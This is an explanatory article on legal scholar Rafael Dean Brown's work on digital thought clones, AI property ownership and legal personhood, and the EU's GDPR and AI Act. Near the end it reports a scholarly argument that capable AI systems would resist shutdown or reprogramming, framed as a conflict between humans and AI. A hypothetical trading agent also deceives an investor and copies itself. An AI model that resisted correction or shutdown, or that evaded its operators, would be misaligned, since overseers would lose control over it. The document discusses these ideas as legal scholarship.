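# Rafael Dean Brown's career and work on AI, data and technology law

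## Career, collaborators and publications

Rafael Dean Brown is an American-trained legal scholar who has taught at Qatar University College of Law, in Doha, since 2015. He writes on artificial intelligence, personal data and financial technology, and others mostly cite him for one of three ideas. With his colleague Jon Truby, he described the "digital thought clone", a continuously updated replica of a living person's known data and behaviour that a company could use to predict and influence their decisions. Writing alone, he asked whether owning property could make an AI system a legal person, something that can hold rights or bear duties under the law. With Truby and two others, he argued that firms should test risky AI under a regulator's supervision, to complement strict liability (a duty to pay for harm even without fault).

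Brown earned his law degree (Juris Doctor) at Case Western Reserve University School of Law in Ohio. Before moving to Doha, he also taught there as Assistant Director of Academic Support for the school's master of laws (LL.M.) program. According to Qatar University's *Jean Monnet Team* page, he spent over nine years teaching legal research, writing and analysis to foreign-trained lawyers from more than 60 countries. He also ran training in India, Sri Lanka, the Philippines and the United States for the legal process outsourcing industry, whose firms do research, document review and similar work for lawyers elsewhere.

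Qatar University appointed Brown Clinical Assistant Professor in its legal skills department. In American academic usage, a "clinical" post centres on practical training. He still held that title in 2020, when a Kuwaiti law journal published his *Challenging the Enforcement of Emergency Arbitrator Decisions*. He has held office in the university's Faculty Senate and belongs to its Centre for Law and Development, a research unit that Truby directed. Qatar University's *Our Team* page defines the Centre's affiliates as academics or active researchers who regularly publish on law and development questions relevant to Qatar.

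The most recent dated record of Brown's position is the December 2025 author note in *Enhancing the EU AI Act with CSR* (Brown, Harmon and Yaacoub, 2025). It lists him as a clinical associate professor, which is a promotion, with more than 20 years of experience teaching law. Neither the note nor the university's biography mentions a bar admission or any time in legal practice.

Brown is a "Jean Monnet Convenor", according to the same note. The European Union funds courses about itself at universities worldwide under the name of Jean Monnet, one of its founders. The Centre opened such a programme in March 2021, as The Peninsula reported in *QU Center for Law and Development launches Jean Monnet Module* (2021). Brown's part was a short seminar on writing policy briefs. In 2023 he also took on the nine-hour course in European environmental law that Truby had taught in the previous two years,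 according to Qatar University's *Jean Monnet Courses* page.

Two European laws matter for nearly everything Brown has written on AI. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, is the EU's main law on how organisations may collect and use personal data, meaning information about identifiable people. The AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021 and the EU adopted in 2024, sorts AI systems by risk. It bans some uses, sets special requirements for "high-risk AI" (systems that may seriously affect health, safety or fundamental rights) and imposes few or no requirements on most others. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its rules start to apply at different times, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying parts of it until 2027 (Heesen and Ekstrand, 2025, *EU proposal to delay parts of its AI Act signal a policy shift*).

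Both laws reach companies outside Europe, which is one reason they matter to a law teacher in Doha. Brown and colleagues point out that the adopted AI Act covers a foreign firm's system if the firm deploys it in the EU or if someone uses its output there. Truby and Brown published the clone paper before the Commission had proposed an AI Act, and the 2021 sandbox paper could discuss only the proposal.

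### Collaborators and funding

Brown has written most of his technology papers with the same three people, each from a different field. Truby is an environmental lawyer with a doctorate in environmental taxation. He had already published on Bitcoin's energy consumption and, in 2018, on reforming London's regulatory sandbox, a scheme that lets financial firms test new products under a regulator's supervision, usually with some rules relaxed. Andrew Dahdal works on commercial and financial law in the Gulf and wrote a textbook on business law in Qatar. Imad Antoine Ibrahim specializes in international water law and has also studied blockchain, the shared digital ledger behind cryptocurrencies.

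The Qatar National Research Fund funded the sandbox paper under grant NPRP11C-1229-170007. The same grant number appears in Qatar University's *Publications*, the Centre's own list, on a 2021 report in which Ibrahim collected experts' views on regulating blockchain in Qatari trade finance. The group's best-known proposal on AI liability therefore shared its funding with work on financial technology, which may help explain why the group chose the sandbox, a tool that financial regulators had tried first.

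The four were still publishing together in 2025 and 2026. In *Decentralized Autonomous Organization and AI Legal Personhood*, Brown, Dahdal and colleagues (2025) ask whether the legal status available to some organisations run by blockchain software might extend to an AI in full control of one. By then the National University of Singapore listed Truby as a visiting associate research professor. In *Diplomacy in the age of AI*, Truby, Dahdal and colleagues (2026), with Brown as third author, discuss how the race to build AI has intensified competition between states and created new opportunities for cooperation.

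### Publications

The table lists Brown's main works by date of first publication. The journals printed the clone and sandbox papers the year after they appeared online, so some citations give the later year. The table omits short or unrelated pieces, such as a 2017 note on Qatar's drone rules and a 2021 article with K. Reza on teaching materials for second-language writing. Library records list him as both Rafael Brown and Rafael Dean Brown.

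| Year | Work | Authors | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | *Towards a Qatar Cybersecurity Capability Maturity Model with a Legislative Framework* | Brown | Cybersecurity law in Qatar |
| 2020 | *Banking on AI* | Truby, Brown, Dahdal | AI rules for the financial sector |
| 2020 | *Challenging the Enforcement of Emergency Arbitrator Decisions* | Brown | International arbitration |
| 2020 | *Human Digital Thought Clones* | Truby, Brown | Personal data and micro-targeting |
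| 2021 | *Property Ownership and the Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligence* | Brown | Legal status of AI |
| 2021 | *A Sandbox Approach to Regulating High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Applications* | Truby, Brown, Ibrahim, Caudevilla Parellada | Liability and supervised testing |
| 2022 | *Mending Lacunas in the EU's GDPR and Proposed Artificial Intelligence Regulation* | Brown, Truby, Ibrahim | Gaps in EU law |
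| 2022 | *Open But Inaccessible* | Brown, Ibrahim | AI and open government data |
| 2022 | *Big Data Analytics and Its Impact on Basin Water Agreements and International Water Law* | Ibrahim, Truby, Brown | Shared groundwater |
| 2022 | *Blockchain, Climate Damage, and Death* | Truby, Brown, Dahdal, Ibrahim | Emissions from Bitcoin and digital collectibles |
| 2023 | *Regulatory Options for Vehicle Telematics Devices* | Truby, Brown, Ibrahim | Data that vehicles record |
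| 2025 | *Decentralized Autonomous Organization and AI Legal Personhood* | Brown, Dahdal, Ibrahim, Truby | Legal status of AI |
| 2025 | *Legal Aspects of Telematics for Law Enforcement* | Al-Shamari, Truby, Brown, Ibrahim | Police use of vehicle data |
| 2025 | *Enhancing the EU AI Act with CSR* | Brown, Harmon, Yaacoub | Voluntary duties of companies |
| 2026 | *Diplomacy in the age of AI* | Truby, Dahdal, Brown, Ibrahim | AI and relations between states |
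| 2026 | *Regulatory Autonomy and AI Sovereignty* | Brown, Özlük | AI policy in Türkiye |

Qatar University's records differ on author order for two works. For *Banking on AI*, the Centre's list has Truby first and Brown last, while the university's *Browsing College of Law by Title*, a page of its online repository, has Brown first. The table follows the journal's order, and Brown's 2025 article also cites the paper under Truby's name. For the water-law work, the Centre's list starts with Truby, while Qatar University's *Browsing Center for Law & Development Research by Title* starts with Ibrahim, whose field is water law.

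### Arbitration and water law

The 2020 arbitration article is about emergency arbitrators, not AI. Companies that trade across borders often agree to settle disputes before private arbitrators instead of in court. Appointing the arbitrators can take weeks or months, and in that time one side may move its assets or let evidence disappear. Many arbitration institutions therefore offer to appoint a single emergency arbitrator within days, who can order temporary measures until the full tribunal is formed.

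An emergency order can be hard to enforce if the losing side ignores it. The New York Convention of 1958 requires courts in member states to enforce foreign arbitral awards, but lawyers disagree about whether a temporary decision by someone who will usually not sit on the final tribunal counts as an "award". Singapore and Hong Kong have made emergency orders enforceable by statute. Elsewhere, a party may win an order that no court will enforce. In the abstract held by Qatar University, Brown starts from a growing consensus that emergency arbitration will remain part of the international system. If he is right, courts and legislatures will find it harder to ignore the doubt over enforcement.

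The 2022 water-law study, which Brown wrote with Ibrahim and Truby, is closer to his usual subjects because it is about data. The Ramotswa aquifer lies under the border between Botswana and South Africa. Neither country can manage it well without knowing how much water the other pumps and how fast rain refills the aquifer, so international water law calls for states that share water to exchange information. Big data analytics, the computer analysis of very large and varied sets of measurements, could change how much each country knows. The three write in the abstract at Qatar University that such methods are already transforming the water sector. They use Ramotswa to study the effect on agreements between states that share a basin.

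### The 2025 article on corporate responsibility

Brown's most recent full discussion of the adopted AI Act is an article on corporate social responsibility, the idea that companies owe society more than profit and obedience to the law. He wrote it with Aaron Harmon and Salim Yaacoub, two colleagues at the law college. They list nine problems that they think the Act cannot solve by itself. For instance, enforcement falls to authorities in 27 member states, and some governments may not pay for it. The Act does not apply where a system's use and output stay wholly outside the EU. The legally responsible "provider" is also often hard to identify, since many developers may have contributed to one system and some of the code may be open source.

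Their remedy is for companies to do more than the law requires. A firm would set up an ethics committee, assess the impact of its systems, report its own problems and keep a record of outside contributors. Even a firm with no presence in the EU would adopt the Act's principles. They expect such firms to gain public trust and a head start in complying with future regulation.

They also concede that voluntary schemes have no enforcement mechanism and can end in symbolic compliance. They understate this problem, because the gaps matter most with companies that would rather not comply, and those companies are the least likely to volunteer. The advice might well help a careful firm, but it does little about a careless one. They argue from statutes and management theory, without data on how companies behave, and they call for empirical studies of that behavior.

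### Brown's own views and shared ones

Brown is the sole author of three of the sixteen works in the table, and only one of those three, the 2021 paper on property and personhood, is about AI. Its argument can safely be attributed to him alone. In his December 2025 author note, he lists AI legal personhood among his specialities. He first wrote on the subject with Truby, Dahdal and Ibrahim in the 2025 chapter, so the extension of the argument to blockchain organisations is the work of all four.

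Brown's other work on AI is all joint, and its claims belong to all the co-authors. Truby probably contributed more than Brown to the sandbox proposal. He is listed first on both the sandbox paper and the clone paper, though author order is weak evidence of who thought of what, and law journals seldom publish a statement of contributions. He had also proposed reforms to financial sandboxes three years before the group applied the idea to AI, and in 2020 he wrote alone about the dangers of large technology companies releasing experimental AI without regulation.

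## Digital thought clones and control of personal data

In *Human digital thought clones* (2020), Truby and Brown defined a digital thought clone as "a replica of all known data and behaviour on a specific living person". It records the person's choices, preferences, habits and ways of deciding as they happen. Probably no company could hold literally all known data, since many firms each have some of the data on any one person. The clone is better read as the end point of a trend, as it is in the paper's abstract, where the pursuit of ever more accurate consumer data leads towards it.

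The trend starts with the ordinary advertising profile, which places a shopper in a group, such as women in their thirties who buy running shoes. Micro-targeting uses data about one person to tailor an advertisement, price or message to them. A digital thought clone would add a model of how that person makes decisions.

Truby and Brown call a digital thought clone a kind of "digital twin", a term from engineering. *What Is a Digital Twin?* traces the idea to Michael Grieves, who in 2002 described a virtual counterpart of a manufactured product. Engineers can check a model of a jet engine against known physics and readings from sensors in the engine, but nobody has an equivalent check for a model of a person's thoughts. *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor* (Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani, 2026) questions whether the term suits AI models of people.

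A thought clone is also different from a chatbot that imitates someone. Fenwick and Jurcys (2025), in *Digital Twins Demand a New Social Contract*, give the example of LuFlot, a text-based tool built on the writings of the philosopher Luciano Floridi. People use LuFlot by talking to it, whereas a thought clone doesn't have to talk to anyone, and its human source may not know that it exists. Liu, Shirvani and colleagues (2025), in *Social Media Clones*, make the same distinction. They place Truby and Brown's idea in marketing and reserve their own term for software that responds to others as its source would. *Talking to an AI Mirror* (2025), on mental-health chatbots modelled on their own users, credits Truby and Brown with having "developed" the thought clone, although they described the idea and built no software.

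### From data to a changed decision

A Gulf Times summary of the paper lists the data sources as apps, social media accounts, gadgets, GPS tracking, public records, and online and offline behaviour. A company would feed this data into a model of the person and keep the model up to date. An algorithm would then run simulations on the model to test, for example, whether the person would buy if the price fell by 5% or the offer came in the evening. According to Truby, the purpose is to find which factors would produce a different decision before the company tries them on the person. The company would then change the price, message or timing that the person sees.

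The simulation is the hardest step because someone's past purchases reveal much less about how she would act under new conditions than under those she has already met. Companies usually fill that gap by showing different versions of an offer to different customers and comparing the results. Even a good clone would therefore probably depend on data about other people.

In Truby and Brown's pricing example, a company predicts whether a shopper will compare prices online, and charges more if the shopper won't. As an invented illustration, suppose a shop buys headphones for $70, normally sells them for $100 and is considering charging $115. A shopper who compares prices will pay $100 but not $115, while one who doesn't will pay either. If the clone predicts a 10% chance of comparing, the higher price brings an expected profit of 0.9 × $45 = $40.50, against a certain $30 at the normal price. If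 the chance is 60%, the expected profit falls to 0.4 × $45 = $18. With these figures, the higher price is more profitable on average whenever the chance of comparing is below one in three.

Suppose half the shop's customers are of each kind. If the shop can't tell them apart, charging everyone $115 earns an average of $29.25 per customer, slightly less than $30, so it keeps its current price. If it can predict which customers seldom compare, it can profitably overcharge only them, which raises the average to $35.25.

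The other two cases concern finance. A bank might use a clone to predict whether an applicant would repay a loan. A health insurer might predict future illness from someone's diet, gym membership, daily walking distance (from their phone's location history) and social circle (from their contacts and social media groups). Truby and Brown's worry about manipulation applies much less to these cases than to the headphones, because neither firm needs to influence the applicant. The applicant's complaint is that they were refused a loan or insurance because of a prediction. That complaint may be fair even if the prediction was right.

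### How well AI models predict one person

Brown told the paper's readers that the Netflix documentary *The Social Dilemma* "affirmed" the research. In the film, former technology executives describe how their companies predict and hold users' attention. This is weak evidence for digital thought clones, because an algorithm can learn what keeps people scrolling without replicating how any one of them thinks.

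In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues tested replicas directly. They interviewed 1,000 people for two hours each and gave the transcripts to AI models, which then answered questions as those people. *Who Owns My AI Twin?* (Jurcys, Greenwald and colleagues, 2026) reports that the replicas reproduced participants' answers 85% as accurately as the participants themselves did when asked again. The 85% is relative to the participants' own consistency, so if they repeated 80% of their answers (an invented figure), the replicas would match 68%.

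*Digital twins are funhouse mirrors* reports more discouraging results. Each twin was made by giving a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, one participant's responses to a large set of psychological and social-science measures. The paper describes the dataset as the most comprehensive public one for making such twins. Twins with the full data were only marginally more accurate about individuals than twins with only demographic facts, such as age or sex.

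They also compared the twins with XGBoost, a standard statistical method that combines many small decision trees. For each question, they trained XGBoost on some participants' answers to that question. The twins never saw those answers. On average, the twins did only as well as XGBoost trained on about 75 people's answers. That is still useful to a firm with a new product and no sales history. But a large retailer has far more than 75 past customers to learn from, and ordinary statistics may give it most of what a language-model clone could, for less money.

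Both experiments used what people said in interviews and questionnaires. Years of recorded purchases may predict the next purchase better, and newer models may make better use of the same data, so a company might make more accurate predictions than those in the experiments. A company also doesn't need much accuracy to profit. If the headphone shop sorts its customers correctly 60% of the time, it earns an average of $31.50 from each one it marks up, compared with $30 at the normal price. This invented example favours weak predictions, because the two prices were almost equally profitable to begin with. Truby and Brown probably overestimated how closely a machine can copy a mind, but their concern about pricing doesn't depend on a close copy.

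### The case for ownership and control

The legal argument, as the Gulf Times summary presents it, runs roughly as follows:

1. Companies can combine a person's data to predict and steer their decisions, often without their knowledge.
2. This reduces the person's ability to choose freely.
3. Existing views of privacy are outmoded. One sorts information into public and private. The other looks at the relationships in which information arises, and at whom it concerns and affects.
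4. The law should therefore start from the person, who decides at the outset of using a service whether their data stays protected for good or until they freely waive the protection.
5. The GDPR and the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 give other governments a foundation for such laws.

Two principles support the fourth step. Under the ownership principle, data belongs to the person, and certain data has inherent protection. Under the control principle, people can change what kinds of data a company collects and whether it stores them.

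The third step is a strong objection to the first view of privacy. A clone could consist largely of facts that are harmless or public one by one, such as a street address or a gym visit, and a rule that protects only secrets would not cover the combination. The step is a weaker objection to the second view, which resembles the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's "contextual integrity", under which information should move only in ways that fit the setting it came from. An insurer that reads someone's gym records clearly breaks that rule, so Truby and Brown's insurance case is a good argument for the second view, which they call outmoded.

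The principle of control is not much of a departure from existing ideas either. Baruh and Popescu write in *Temporal selves under siege* that control over personal information has been the dominant answer to privacy questions for decades, in law and in everyday thinking. The ownership principle is more radical, and it fits poorly with the call for laws like the GDPR, which gives people rights over data about them without making them its owners. According to Jurcys and colleagues, lawmakers moved away from ownership and towards such rights while drafting the GDPR, and most American and European legal scholars have firmly rejected exclusive ownership of data.

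One reason to reject the ownership principle is that much data concerns several people. The insurance case uses an applicant's phone contacts, and every entry is also data about someone else. If one friend waives protection and the other does not, the principle doesn't settle whether the insurer may use the entry. A more serious problem is that a company can predict a person's behaviour from other people's data. XGBoost in the twin experiment learned from other participants' answers, and a shop can learn from other customers' purchases in the same way. Even if someone withholds nearly everything except their postcode and phone model, the shop can make predictions about them from the behaviour of people who share those details.

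Consent is the other weak point. Truby asked whether users give informed consent if companies use misleading terms. But a user who never opens the terms understands just as little, even when they are clear. Protection by default helps that user only until a service asks them to waive it with one click at sign-up. Inherent protection for some data is more promising, provided users cannot waive it. "Ownership" is a poor name for such protection, since owners can normally sell what they own.

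### What European law already covers

The GDPR already covered profiling when Truby and Brown wrote about thought clones. It defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates aspects of a person, for instance by predicting their economic situation, health, preferences, reliability or behaviour. This definition comes close to describing a thought clone. People can object to profiling for direct marketing at any time, and the company must then stop. They also have a right not to face purely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions such as explicit consent.

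In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice extended this protection in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The adopted AI Act goes further and classes most systems that judge individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk. It does the same for systems that assess risk or set prices for individuals in life and health insurance, so European law now covers both of Truby and Brown's financial cases.

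EU law does much less about the $15 markup on the headphones. The markup is probably not a "significant" effect under the GDPR, and the AI Act's ban on manipulative systems requires significant harm. EU consumer law makes online sellers disclose when they have personalized a price automatically, but it doesn't ban the practice. So a country that copied the GDPR, as the paper urges, might still allow the pricing the paper warns about unless it also had a rule on prices.

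### Owning one's AI twin

Jurcys and colleagues revive the ownership idea for "AI twins", their term for digital replicas of real people. They take three tests from Roman property law: an asset must have clear boundaries, be under the owner's exclusive control, and be of value to the owner. They first apply these tests to data that someone gathers from different services into a private store, on their own device or in a personal cloud. The store has clear limits, only its owner controls access to it, and people value their data. They argue that whoever owns the data should also own the twin built from it, because the data gives the twin its identity and the software around it is replaceable.

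They recognize that control is the difficult test, because the company that hosts a twin stays involved for as long as the twin runs, unlike a watchmaker who has sold a watch. If the company can cut the connection, they write, ownership becomes "illusory". They therefore want owners to have guarantees against disconnection and the ability to move a twin between platforms.

The conclusion is similar to Truby and Brown's, but none of the 89 footnotes in the January 2026 draft cites them. (The journal version, *Who owns my AI twin?* (2026), followed in June.) The two papers deal with nearly opposite situations. Jurcys and colleagues discuss a twin that a person makes and uses, and they limit ownership to what is inside the private store. A thought clone is made from copies that companies hold outside that store, so the argument Jurcys and colleagues make works best where the problem Truby and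 Brown describe does not arise.

Their step from data to twin is also open to doubt. In the funhouse-mirrors experiment, adding personal data barely improved the twins' predictions of individuals. It should have improved them much more if personal data supplied most of a twin's value. Most of what those twins could do came from a language model trained on other people's writing. This objection is weaker for a twin of an expert, because users want what is in the expert's lectures and papers.

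*Ethics of 'digital duplicates' or AI simulations of real people* (2026) evaluates a replica by the harm it could do and whether its use is proportionate, rather than by ownership. The answer can differ between fields such as medicine and entertainment. This approach suits the insurance case better, because the applicant may not care who owns a record of their walks as long as no insurer can use it against them.

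### Whether a clone has a status of its own

Truby and Brown also ask whether a person's privacy extends to their clone. They think the law must distinguish the clone from its biological source. They consider it relevant whether the clone is conscious, but far more important whether its consciousness would be the same as the source's.

*Mindclone Technoselves* discusses whether a "mindclone", which combines a person's digitized memories with software that reproduces their apparent consciousness, shares that person's legal identity or has its own. The answer could decide who is bound by a promise the mindclone makes. A marketing clone makes no promises and need not be conscious under Truby and Brown's definition, so the law can protect it simply as data about a living person. The GDPR does not cover the dead, though member states may make their own rules. A company could keep a clone after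 the person it copies has died and can no longer object.

### Later papers on data

By 2022 Brown was more critical of the European model. In *Mending Lacunas in the EU's GDPR and Proposed Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Brown, Truby and Ibrahim (2022) argue that the EU missed chances to make its data law and its planned AI rules work together. They say its ad hoc approach left gaps because it never fully brought data and algorithms into one framework. This matters for thought clones because they both store personal data and act on it.

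The adopted AI Act did not remove the divide. IAPP's *EU Digital Laws* (2026), a guide from an association of privacy professionals, describes the Act as a product safety law and the GDPR as a law of fundamental rights. According to the guide, the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in 2025, is likely to change both. Yazğan notes in *The GDPR and the US Algorithmic Accountability Act* (2026) that their adequacy in practice remains contested.

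*Regulatory options for vehicle telematics devices* (Truby, Brown and Ibrahim, 2023) covers a narrower technology that is already in use. Telematics devices record how someone drives. Insurers use the data to reward safe drivers and penalize dangerous ones, and traffic authorities can use it for planning. Truby, Brown and Ibrahim compare American and European rules to look for a balance between driver safety, data privacy and data security.

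Like the thought clone, telematics follows one person continuously, predicts what they will do and adjusts a price. But other road users benefit if it makes a dangerous driver slow down, and the ownership principle doesn't account for them. The principle may not protect the driver much either, because once careful drivers share their data for a discount, an insurer can infer that those who refuse are riskier on average and charge them more without seeing their data.

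## Whether AI can own property and be a legal person

In the clone paper, Truby and Brown wanted data to belong to the person it describes. At about the same time, Brown considered whether an AI system could itself own property. *Property ownership and the legal personhood of artificial intelligence* (Brown, 2021) concludes that legislators may make weak AI an owner and a legal person, but not strong AI. Brown uses "weak AI" for systems that still depend on human programming or intervention, and "strong AI" for hypothetical systems that could act independently as a human does. *Information & Communications Technology Law* published the paper online in 2020 and in print in 2021, in volume 30, issue 2.

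The European Parliament had already asked the Commission in 2017 to consider whether the most advanced robots might become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause, as Chesterman (2026) recounts in *From Slaves to Synths?* Lord Hodge, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, had also raised the idea of robots owning property, according to Legal Futures' *Let robots own property, Supreme Court justice suggests*.

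### Why Brown starts from property

*Legal Personhood*, an introduction to the concept, says that lawyers usually define legal persons as beings that hold rights "and/or" duties. Brown thinks people often misunderstand which of these personhood requires. Ownership suits his purpose because it involves both rights and duties. The owner of a house may keep strangers out, but must pay any property tax and stop the roof from falling on passers-by. He accepts that ownership is only one of the rights a legal person may have, along with the rights to make contracts and to sue.

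Earlier writers had discussed AI as an owner of land or copyright. Brown gives more weight to data, which AI mainly relies on and which he calls "arguably the most valuable property today". He suggests that society may come to see an AI system as separate from its data and as possessing and controlling that data.

But data may not be property at all. Low, Wan and Wu (2022) point out in *The Future of Machines* that most legal systems recognise no property in information, because one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else. They also find the usual argument for owning data circular, because it bases ownership on control and control on ownership. Their criticism is directed at the claim that people own data about themselves, but it applies equally to an AI. It weakens Brown's reason for choosing data more than his conclusion, since an AI might hold other assets. Cryptocurrency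 is a better example for him, because nobody can validly spend the same coin twice.

### The argument from guardianship

Brown's reasoning can be set out in six steps:

1. Something that can own property can hold rights and bear duties, which is what the law asks of a legal person.
2. The law already lets companies, rivers and idols hold property, with humans acting for them.
3. Weak AI relies on its programmer's code and data, so a human guardian could likewise exercise property rights for it.
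4. The law may therefore grant ownership and personhood to weak AI.
5. Strong AI could take possession of property and use it beyond the control of humans and the law, which would threaten existing ideas of ownership and social order.
6. The law may therefore not grant ownership and personhood to strong AI.

The second step describes existing law. Indian courts treat a Hindu idol as the owner of property that worshippers give it, and a human manager looks after the property. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, and two appointed people speak for it.

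Brown also uses the history of the *persona ficta*, or fictitious person, an idea from Roman law that church lawyers developed in the Middle Ages. Only an act of the state could create one. Following the scholar Deiser, he writes that the medieval version could not own or recover property without relying on the right of an individual member. The powers of a modern company came later. Brown reads the fictitious person's rights as based on human will, and he proposes that the law attribute the programmer's will to a weak AI in the same way.

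These precedents show that a legislature could make weak AI an owner, but not that it should. The sixth step, by contrast, is based on danger, so "may" means something different in the two conclusions. Chesterman separates whether the law could give AI personhood from whether it should. He writes that most legal systems could and none has to, and in his view all should refrain for now.

Brown considers weak AI closer to an infant with a guardian than to a river or an idol, because it depends on its programmer. The comparison fits that dependence but not the purpose of guardianship. A guardian manages a child's money to meet the child's needs, such as food and schooling. A trading program has no such needs, so whoever manages its money will be doing so for somebody else. Children also gain control of their property when they grow up, whereas on Brown's view an AI that outgrew its guardian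 would lose the right to own anything.

It is also hard to say who the guardian would be, because the programmer who built a general AI model may never have heard of the business that uses it to trade. Brown and his co-authors found the same difficulty with the AI Act's "provider" in 2025.

A company avoids the problem of purpose, since its managers hold property for the benefit of shareholders. But Low and colleagues reject this analogy too. A company is partly made of people, and the threat of punishment works because directors and employees respond to it. An AI system is purely technical, so they expect criminal liability to almost disappear if the AI is the offender. Brown's guardian would partly answer this objection by providing a human to deter, but a legislature could impose duties on that human without making the AI a legal person.

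### From tool to agent to owner

Brown predicts that legislators will recognise AI as an owner in stages, as happened with companies. At first the law will treat AI as a tool that cannot own anything. Next it will treat AI as an agent, meaning someone who acts for another person and can bind them to a contract. Finally, as AI becomes more autonomous, it will come to own digital assets.

The second stage requires a change in the law. Brown notes that Qatar, like many countries, defines an agent as a person. On a strict reading, this definition excludes software, although software already makes contracts on people's behalf. He calls this a gap that will probably cause legal disputes.

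For the second stage, Brown relies on Rothenberg's *Can Siri 10.0 Buy Your Home?* (2016), which imagines a robot named Clive in three roles. In the first, Clive is an estate agent who arranges sales for an employer. In the second, he operates much like a company, with a board of directors, and buys run-down houses, repairs them and sells them at a profit for shareholders. In the third, he buys whatever he can afford, as a human would. Rothenberg favours the first two roles and would leave the third to Congress, because he thinks American law protects land ownership partly for the sake of human self-respect.

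Brown writes that AI would own property as an agent under Rothenberg's arrangement. But Rothenberg says that Clive, as an estate agent, is only assisting in a transaction, so he owns nothing in that role. Clive becomes an owner in his second role, which depends on company law. Recognising AI as an agent would therefore not bring it much closer to owning property.

Brown thinks guardianship could not contain a strong AI, but Rothenberg thinks it would suit one, and this difference is more awkward for Brown. Clive is a strong AI with a mind of his own, and Rothenberg would still let him own land under human oversight. Rothenberg compares full ownership by Clive to ownership by a thirteen-year-old with Einstein's IQ, who still needs a guardian.

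It is also unclear whether the law needs AI agents. Rothenberg cites two American cases from the 1970s. In one, an insurer's computer mistakenly reinstated a customer's policy, and the court held the insurer to the reinstated policy. In the other, the court held a bank responsible for money that a customer had deposited in a cash machine. Rothenberg takes the cases as a framework for robot agents, though neither court called the machine an agent. They seem to be better evidence that courts can hold a business responsible for its machines without giving the machines any status. Chesterman makes the same point about a model American statute, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which validates contracts made by software without recognising the software as a person. Qatar could adopt a similar rule to close the gap Brown identified.

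Politics has not followed Brown's order so far. Brakel (2026) reports in *Should AIs be people too?* that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed "non-human corporations" in June 2026, while legislators in several American states have moved to prohibit AI personhood. Brakel, who opposes personhood, also cites a poll from that month in which 77% of registered voters said AI should always be a tool under human control, and only 11% said advanced systems should eventually be eligible for rights or personhood. Still, Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, thinks current trends point to some eventual recognition because law develops by analogy, although Ehrett would rather keep treating AI as a tool.

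### A software agent with a wallet

In this invented case, it is hard to say whether the AI is weak or strong. A trader gives a software agent a digital wallet holding $50,000 in cryptocurrency. The agent chooses and completes trades without her approval, but she can switch it off. It then places fake orders that mislead another investor, who loses $80,000 and has a valid claim for the full amount.

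If the law treats the agent as a tool, the trader owns the coins. The agent controls them without owning them, just as a thief can drive a car he doesn't own. This distinction also matters for Brown's forecast, because his examples of AI gaining property include money laundering and hiding digital assets, which are cases of possession, not ownership. The people behind these schemes would probably welcome a rule that the assets belonged to the AI.

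The trader owns the tool, so she would normally have to pay the victim, although the exact rule depends on whether liability requires fault. All her assets can be used to pay the claim, so the victim can recover the full $80,000 if the trader has that much.

If the agent is a legal person with the trader as its guardian, and the victim can claim only against the agent, the victim gets at most $50,000. If the agent has already lost $40,000 on other trades, he gets $10,000. Kurki (2019), in *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences*, notes that an AI would have to be able to own property before it could be liable for harm it causes, so Brown is right to connect the two. But an AI that can own property may not own enough to pay for the harm. Chesterman calls a claim against an AI that owns nothing an empty formality.

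The trader has a reason to take more risk, because she can collect the agent's profits as a management fee and leave its victims with whatever is in the wallet. Low and colleagues give this moral hazard as their first practical reason against AI personhood. The law could protect victims by making the guardian pay the shortfall or buy insurance, but those measures would work just as well if the trader owned the wallet.

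Chesterman finds existing law adequate for the near term. He would strengthen it by making code traceable, imposing strict duties of oversight and requiring money to be available to cover possible harm. Where an AI system needs a separate legal entity, people could set up a company for it. In the example, the trader could put the wallet in a limited company. That would cap what the victim can recover, but courts can already look behind a company used for fraud. *The Legal Personality of Artificial Intelligence … Misguided Preemption*, an article in a Kuwaiti law journal, likewise concludes that AI never needed legal personality. Chesterman accepts, however, that superintelligence, AI that surpasses humans in every domain, might force a more fundamental change.

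The agent is hard to place in Brown's categories. It seems to be weak AI because it runs on code written by humans and can be switched off. But it buys and sells without human intervention, and Brown says that weak AI would ultimately need some such intervention to exercise property rights. The classification depends on whether the test is who wrote the code, who approves each act or who can stop it, and these tests give different results once software can act for long periods by itself.

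Brown's worry about strong AI is about control, so he probably needs the third test, but even that test is incomplete. If only the agent holds the cryptographic key to the wallet, switching it off may leave the coins inaccessible to everyone. The victim cares whether a court can get the money back, which depends more on who else has the key than on how intelligent the agent is.

The agent might copy itself to other computers, and nobody might be able to trace it to the trader. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, explains that property law can treat untraceable property as abandoned and assign it to a new owner. AI systems that copy and govern themselves complicate such rules. They also complicate Brown's proposal, because if a thousand copies share one key, it is unclear which of them is the owner.

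A law can grant some parts of personhood without granting all of them. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, describe personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies can assign separately. In the wallet example, a legislature might let victims sue the agent and require a reserve fund to pay them, without giving the agent any right to keep its profits. This would address more of the example than either of Brown's categories does.

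### Property rights for the most capable AI

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Brown about strong AI. They consider systems at least as capable as humans that pursue goals people don't want. Under present law, a company would own such an AI as property and have good reason to switch it off or reprogram it, which would give the AI good reason to resist.

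They model this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked. If humans and AI leave each other alone, each side gets 3,000 points. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5,000 and the victim gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000.

Salib and Goldstein then let AI make enforceable contracts. A single trade earns each side only 3 points, but the two can trade repeatedly, whereas an attack ends the game. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking. Contracts are of little use to an AI if anyone may take what it earns, so it needs the right to own property. It also needs the right to sue people who harm it.

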